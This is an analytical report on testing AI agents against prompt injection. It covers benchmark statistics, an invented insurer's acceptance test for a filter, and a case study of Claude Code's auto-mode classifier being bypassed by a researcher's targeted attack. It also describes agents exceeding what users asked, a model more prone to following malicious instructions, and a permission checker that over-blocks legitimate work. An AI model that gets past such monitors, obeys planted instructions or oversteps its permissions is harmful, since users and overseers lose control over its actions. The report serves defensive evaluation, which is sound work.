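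Gray Swan had trained the newer version for longer, on more varied attacks and on the 40 test scenarios themselves. Few real attackers would have that last advantage, and Anthropic treats the result as a stress test. Even so, the 8,000 attempts by the older version would have given a very precise estimate of how often that version succeeds, but not of how often a stronger attacker would. More attempts by the same attacker reduce the statistical uncertainty, but only a better attacker can reveal a weakness that the old one couldn't find.

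### Success within k attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying has this chance of at least one success in k attempts:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose one email in a thousand gets through and does harm. An attacker who sends 500 emails, the limit in the insurer's contract, would have a 39% chance of success. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per email would have to be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

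Published results usually rise more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures from a 2025 Gray Swan benchmark: attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. With independent attempts at 4.7%, the rates would have been:

1 − 0.953¹⁰ = 38%

1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ = 99%

The gap at a hundred attempts suggests that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the rest. The average success rate is still 4.7% for one attempt, but it is 34% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan found. Other mixtures would also fit. Similarity between attacks could produce the same shortfall, because an attack is more likely to fail if a similar one has already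 failed. The attempts came from a fixed pool of attacks that Gray Swan had selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic expects determined attackers who work on specific weaknesses to do better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a later test that shows the variation directly. Shade attacked an agent that operates a computer through its screen, making 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in 15 of the 2,800 attempts, or 0.54%. All 15 successes came in one scenario, where the success rate was therefore 7.5%.

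An average of 0.54% describes neither group well. An attacker who found the weak scenario would need only about nine attempts for an even chance of success. A buyer should ask for results by target as well as the average. These results are still uncertain when there are so few targets. If one scenario in 14 was broken, a buyer can conclude only that under 30% of similar scenarios could be broken.

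### The latest figures

Gray Swan's older benchmark became too easy for Claude models, so Anthropic replaced it in its system cards with a newer one. Gray Swan built the new benchmark with the UK and US government institutes and several AI developers. It tests whether instructions planted in an agent's material can cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or unintended payments. These are the success rates for recent Claude models:

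| Model | Benchmark | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | New, 28 scenarios | 0.5% | – | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | New, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | – | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Enlarged, 37 scenarios | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | Enlarged, 37 scenarios | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Opus 5's result went from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. The September benchmark had more scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic had changed the set-up so that an older model answered some requests. The tests therefore don't establish that Opus 5 got worse, though it would appear to if a buyer put the two numbers on one chart.

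Models from other developers did worse. In July, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the lowest rate for any model outside Anthropic. In September, the lowest such rate was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Anthropic published these comparisons, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The September comparison leaves out models that had been contest targets, because participants sometimes develop attacks against a particular model, which then tends to score worse.

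Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic then published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November.

All these figures come from tests of models, or of products built around them, not of stand-alone filters. The insurer can use them to choose the model behind its assistant, but not to predict how well a filter from another supplier will work, because a robust model resists many attacks that a filter would have missed.

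### The same product in different settings

The July system card also gives results by setting, with Anthropic's safeguards off and on. Each cell below shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one did. In all of these tests, the models could reason before acting.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, off | Opus 4.8, on | Opus 5, off | Opus 5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
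| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The browser was the weakest setting for Opus 4.8 without safeguards and the strongest with them. The safeguard in coding and computer use is a probe that inspects whatever a tool returns, while the browser uses auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block the agent's actions. Even the same kind of probe removed 70% of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding but only 28% in computer use.

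In the September benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 0.0% of the time in tool use, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use. Success rates varied even more between settings for Opus 4.6, an older model. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a coding environment, while in a graphical interface attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

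The Decoder reported the 0% for Opus 5 in the browser under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article makes clear that the result depends on auto mode. For 129 clean scenarios, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.3%. The ten attempts at each scenario are not independent, so counting all 1,290 attempts to claim a limit of 0.2% is not justified. When Anthropic repeated the test in September with 110 scenarios, it used attacks first developed against Opus 4.7. The clean results for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in that test are therefore weak evidence of how they would withstand an attacker who studies auto mode and adapts to it.

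A buyer also has to find out which column applies to its own system. VentureBeat points out that customers who build on Anthropic's programming interface get the model without the safeguards in its browser products, so a company with its own browser agent should start from the "off" column. Other developers' figures may not be comparable. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks delivered through connectors, its links to outside services, but that score can't be compared with Anthropic's rates for other attacks in other settings.

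Safeguards can also interact badly. Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier that detects dangerous cybersecurity requests and sends them to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the older version of Shade, this classifier sent 95% of the answered requests to Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded in 9.3% of all attempts. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Zero successes in 369 trials would normally put an upper bound of 0.8% on the success rate, but these requests were not a random sample because the classifier had chosen them. A buyer would get the classifier and both models together, and only a test of the whole system measures how well that combination resists attacks.

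### Checking the automated grader

When attacks rarely succeed, even a low rate of grading errors can produce more false successes than real ones. Suppose an automated test makes 3,000 attempts, three of which succeed, and the grader wrongly marks 0.5% of the failed attempts as successes. The test will report about 18 successes, six times the true number. In an early browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a language model as the grader and found that it raised some false alarms but missed almost no real successes. False alarms make a product look worse than it is. A grader that misses successes is more dangerous for a buyer, because the test may then report no successes even though some attacks worked.

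How many cases to check by hand depends on which error the tester is looking for:

- For false successes, the tester reads every case the grader marked as a success. There are usually few, and under the insurer's contract a single one decides the outcome.
- To find out whether the grader misses successes, the tester gives it at least 59 varied attacks already confirmed as successful on the unfiltered copy. If it recognises them all, its miss rate is probably below 5%.
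- Among the recorded failures, the tester reads the ones that came closest to the goal. A random sample is less useful, because 299 correctly graded failures would still allow an error rate of up to 1%, or about 30 hidden successes in 3,000 attempts.

Reading complete logs can also uncover mistakes in the set-up. Gray Swan found that some tests labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had let the model reason before acting. For Opus 5 in computer use, the figure under that label was 0.39% in July. Anthropic reported 3.57% in September with the correct setting, although some of the increase may come from requests that an older model answered.

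### The insurer's results

The insurer's case and its results are invented. On the first run, the filter blocks 17 of the 18 known attacks and lets all 18 harmless versions through. The missed attack is in a scanned French letter, and the filter's log has no entry for it, so the installation is at fault. The insurer finds that its text-extraction software handles only English and German, adds French and reruns the set. The filter now blocks all 18 known attacks, as well as the attack on the last page of a long document, and the system passes every outage check.

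With the installation fixed, the insurer uses the first day's ordinary emails to set the threshold. The filter then flags 183 of the second day's 200,000 emails. The checking team finds that 12 are real attacks, which leaves 171 false alarms, within the limit of 200. On a similar day, that count could be about 26 higher or lower by chance alone, and repeated emails could widen the difference. The filter also flags 42 of 300 harmless look-alikes, such as security newsletters. The contract sets no limit for these, but the checking team can expect to review emails like them.

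The filter catches 276 of the 300 private attacks, or 92%, against a pass mark of 90%. By family, the result looks less comfortable:

| Caught in the family | Number of families | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 24 | 240 |
| 9 of 10 | 3 | 27 |
| 6 of 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 of 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 of 10 | 1 | 0 |

If all 300 attacks were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. It is about 8 points when calculated from the differences between families, so the filter's true rate on attacks like these could well be below 90%. One more family that the filter missed completely would have lowered its score to 89%, and it would have failed. The contract's requirement applies to the observed rate, though, so the filter passes. If the insurer wanted a safety margin, it should have written one into the requirement.

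In the family that the filter missed completely, the attacker poses as a lawyer following up on an earlier letter. These emails contain nothing that looks like an instruction to a machine, and the insurer's real lawyers write in much the same way.

In the adaptive test, the automated search and the two testers achieve 26 of the 30 goals on the unfiltered copy, above the required 20. On the full system they send 3,210 emails, and the detection software marks 19 as successes. A tester reads all 19 logs and rejects five, because in those cases the assistant had sent the account number to the customer it belonged to. The other 14 are real successes and together achieve four goals.

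For each goal, the tester also reads the three failed attempts that came closest to succeeding, 90 in all. In one, the assistant had in fact sent an invented customer's account number to an outsider, but the software missed it because there were spaces between the digits. This brings the number of goals achieved to five. The tester corrects the software, runs it over every log again and finds no other missed successes.

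In total, 15 of the 3,210 emails succeeded, or 0.5% per attempt, and 5 of the 30 goals were reached, or 17% per goal. A supplier would prefer to quote the 0.5%. Two of the five goals reached were data leaks and three were unauthorised claim files. Four of the five were reached using the same idea as the lawyer emails, although the testers had never seen the private set.

### The decision

The insurer must decide whether to accept the filter and what the assistant may do behind it. The filter has met its limit on false alarms and its pass mark for private attacks, so the insurer has no grounds to reject it under the contract. The whole system has failed its requirement, which allows no attack to achieve its goal. The insurer therefore accepts the filter with the agreed limits on the assistant, which require an employee to approve every reply and claim file.

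Having employees check every reply is expensive. If the assistant drafts 30,000 replies a day and each check takes 20 seconds, the checks take 167 hours a day, the work of about 22 full-time employees. People who work at that speed will also miss things, so the screen should highlight the recipient and any personal data. If the insurer can't find the staff, it has to restrict the assistant further, for example to sorting incoming mail.

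Different results would have led to these decisions:

| Change in the results | Decision |
|---|---|
| The filter catches fewer than 270 of the 300 private attacks | The supplier repairs it for a retest with new attacks. After a second failure, the insurer rejects it |
| The filter wrongly blocks 230 emails on the second day | The insurer raises the threshold and checks it on a third day. If detection then falls below 90%, the filter has failed |
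| The testers achieve one goal instead of five | Accept with the same limits |
| The testers achieve none of the first 30 goals | No decision until they have used the rest of the budget on all 60 |
| The testers achieve none of the 60 goals | Accept, and let the assistant act without approval |
| The testers achieve only 12 goals on the unfiltered copy and none on the full system | No decision until they have proved themselves against an older model |

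Even the 4.9% limit for 60 goals with no failures would be optimistic, because the goals cover only two kinds of harm and use the same routes into the system. The insurer accepted that uncertainty when it wrote the requirement.

If the testers had achieved 25 goals with the filter and 26 without it, the filter would have added almost nothing against skilled attackers. The insurer would still have had to pay, because the supplier had promised only to catch private attacks and limit false alarms, but it could have declined to renew. The testers actually achieved 5 goals with the filter and 26 without it, so the filter is clearly worth having even though an employee checks every reply. It stops many of the emails that would otherwise produce a convincing but harmful draft.

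The supplier now gets examples of the lawyer emails. The insurer starts work on the software rule that allows personal data to be sent only to the email address on each customer's policy, a limit that costs less than 22 jobs. Engineers can check this rule by reading the code and trying every type of message, which gives much firmer evidence than a count of failed attacks.

Before the retest, the insurer amends the requirement in writing. If the testers achieve none of the 30 data-leak goals against the repaired filter and the new rule, the assistant may send replies on its own. Employees will continue to approve claim files until a test also shows that the testers can achieve none of the claim-file goals.

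## A worked case: the outside test of Claude Code's auto mode in 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to ask the user for approval before doing either. In auto mode, a classifier acts as the guardrail, reviewing the agent's planned actions in the user's place. Anthropic made this mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026 and published the evidence for its decision. Nineteen days after the announcement, an outside researcher published an attack that got past the classifier.

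### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes two layers. A probe scans whatever the agent's tools return, such as web pages and files, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A language model then judges the actions the agent proposes. Actions that cannot change anything and edits inside the project folder skip this check, but shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through it.

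The judge first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. It then reconsiders only the actions it flagged, this time with written reasoning. In Anthropic's tests of the March version, the second stage cut the false positive rate on employees' ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The dangerous actions were 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

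The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the judge, and removes tool results so that planted text can't reach the judge. As a result, the judge sometimes cannot tell where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. When the judge blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

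### The case for making it the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, argues that many people had stopped reading permission prompts. Users approved 97% of them but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans ran in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default.

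To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers did coding tasks in a special environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on, refusing about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having them review what auto mode let through would have raised the number of dangerous commands blocked from 937 to 943.

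The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own company's code, so they might have been less careful. The 89% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not state how many different commands it used. If it used only a few dozen, the judge was tested on only a few dozen distinct problems, however many people took part. Since every planted command was dangerous, the study did not measure false alarms.

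Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

A two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, resembled a repair and retest under the insurer's contract. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and withheld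 attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

### The test by Trajectory Labs

Anthropic commissioned a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode's resistance to prompt injection. The company used 72 scenarios that it had withheld from Anthropic, each with an attack planted in material the agent would read. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran every scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

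It also tested the models without an automatic reviewer, and ran the same comparison on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

| Agent | Attack success rate per attempt, no reviewer | With automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

OpenAI's reviewer cut the number of successful attacks on Codex by about two thirds, so this test can measure what a reviewer adds. For Claude, there were almost no successful attacks to prevent. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The low rate is therefore mainly evidence that the models resisted these attacks, and it doesn't show how much auto mode added.

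Anthropic stated several limits of the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results. Trajectory Labs also used its own connection to the browser, so the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard a customer might have. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the post appeared, which could change the comparison. Anthropic also says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

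Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, responded to Anthropic's post the next day. He accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection result.

### Rehberger's attack and Anthropic's reply

On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi) published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. He reported that a targeted attack made Claude Code run an attacker's program in 60% to 80% of attempts. These figures are based on five runs of each of three variants.

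The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and took the position that the real boundary is isolation by the operating system and control over network connections.

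The insurer wanted its contract to make this distinction between a security boundary and a best-effort filter. The reply to Rehberger was consistent with the technical advice in Anthropic's March post, which warned that auto mode could not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. But buyers could easily have got a different impression from Anthropic's publicity. Willison quotes Cat Wu, who had discussed Claude Code's safety with him on stage at a conference in July, as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

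The Next Web found no public response from Anthropic in the days after Rehberger's post. On 22 October, Anthropic updated its August announcement to say that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The update does not mention the attack or a fix for it.

### How both results can be true

With no successes in 720 attempts, the method in the previous section would put the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.4% if every run were independent. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one trial, the limit would be about 4%. The 4% limit is safer, and testing three models does not lower it, because the attacks were the same for each model.

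Rehberger's samples are so small that four successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%. But four successes are still far too many for the true rate to be below either limit. If his attack had worked only 4% of the time, the probability of three or more successes in five runs would have been about six in 10,000.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs measured how often a set of attacks developed against Opus 4.7 worked on newer models, and both limits apply only to attacks like those in that original sample. Rehberger built an attack specifically to test whether the 0% would hold against a targeted attempt. His figure is the success rate of one finished idea in three versions, not an estimate of how often attackers succeed in general. A buyer would also want to know how much work the idea took to develop.

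The attack may not belong to the category that Trajectory Labs was testing. In an update to his post on Rehberger's findings, Willison agreed with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. A test limited to planted instructions could therefore exclude it. The insurer's requirement avoids this gap by specifying the harm an outsider must not be able to cause, whatever the technique.

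### What an adaptive stage would have added

Trajectory Labs' test was better than most of the evidence suppliers offer. An outside group ran it on scenarios Anthropic had not seen, and Anthropic published the number of scenarios and repetitions, the software versions and the results without auto mode. Anthropic still paid for the test, and outsiders can't examine the 72 scenarios to judge how hard they were. But a buyer who read the whole post could work out the 4% limit and learn that the attacks had been developed for an older model.

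The test lacked an attacker who developed attacks against the product itself, as anyone with a subscription can do in private. Trajectory Labs could have kept the harms in its 72 scenarios as goals and given testers a fixed number of attempts and hours to achieve each one against Opus 5 in auto mode.

The testers would first have needed new attacks that regularly succeeded against the agent with auto mode off, because the existing ones were too weak against the newer models to show what the classifier contributed. If they had then confirmed just one success with auto mode on, buyers would have known before the launch that it could fail against a targeted attack.

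An adaptive test might also have shown that auto mode can block attempts to stop an attack. Willison notes that in a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. A false alarm usually wastes some of a developer's time, but these allowed the attack to continue.

### Comparing auto mode with a human reviewer

Anthropic argues that buyers should compare auto mode with the people it replaced, who approved nearly everything, and not with a perfect filter. This is a good argument if a company's developers already click through the prompts or switch them off. The testers caught 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, and they would probably have done no better against an attack made of steps that each look harmless. Nobody has tested people against Rehberger's attack, but the attack gives such a company no reason to go back to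 manual approval.

The argument is weaker for a company whose reviewers are careful. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who checks every action properly, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The people who know a system best may also know rules they never typed into the request, and a classifier has no access to those.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, show how much such rules matter. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old files, with no attacker involved. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the benchmark allowed (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones (37%). Both rates are far worse than Anthropic's. But the benchmark deliberately leaves permissions vague, and for 132 of the 143 forbidden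 actions across the three products, neither the request nor the tool results contained the rule that forbade them.

When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules and submitted the same actions again, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. The starting miss rate was 67%, not the earlier 54%, because the checker's decisions vary between runs. In three runs, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. The added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so a company that writes its own will probably see a smaller improvement. Even so, stating who owns what takes little effort, and a company should do it before judging the filter on its own tasks.

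Using a stronger model as the checker did not bring the same benefit. With Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell to one in 24, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on 224 legitimate actions from another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134.

Other buyers are deciding whether to let an agent work unattended on untrusted web pages with access to passwords or customer data. They could instead withhold the access or run the agent in an isolated environment, so it is not enough for auto mode to do better than a tired reviewer. Rehberger recommends isolation and monitoring even with auto mode on, and Willison agrees. A company can use auto mode inside an isolated environment to catch ordinary mistakes, while the isolation limits what a successful attack can reach.

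The results for human reviewers also matter to the invented insurer, whose fallback relies on employees to approve every reply. Each employee would approve nearly 1,400 replies a day, and the testers in Anthropic's study caught only about one dangerous command in 20 after the first 50 prompts. An email may be easier to check than a shell command, but the insurer should still plant some harmful drafts among the replies to measure how many its staff catch.
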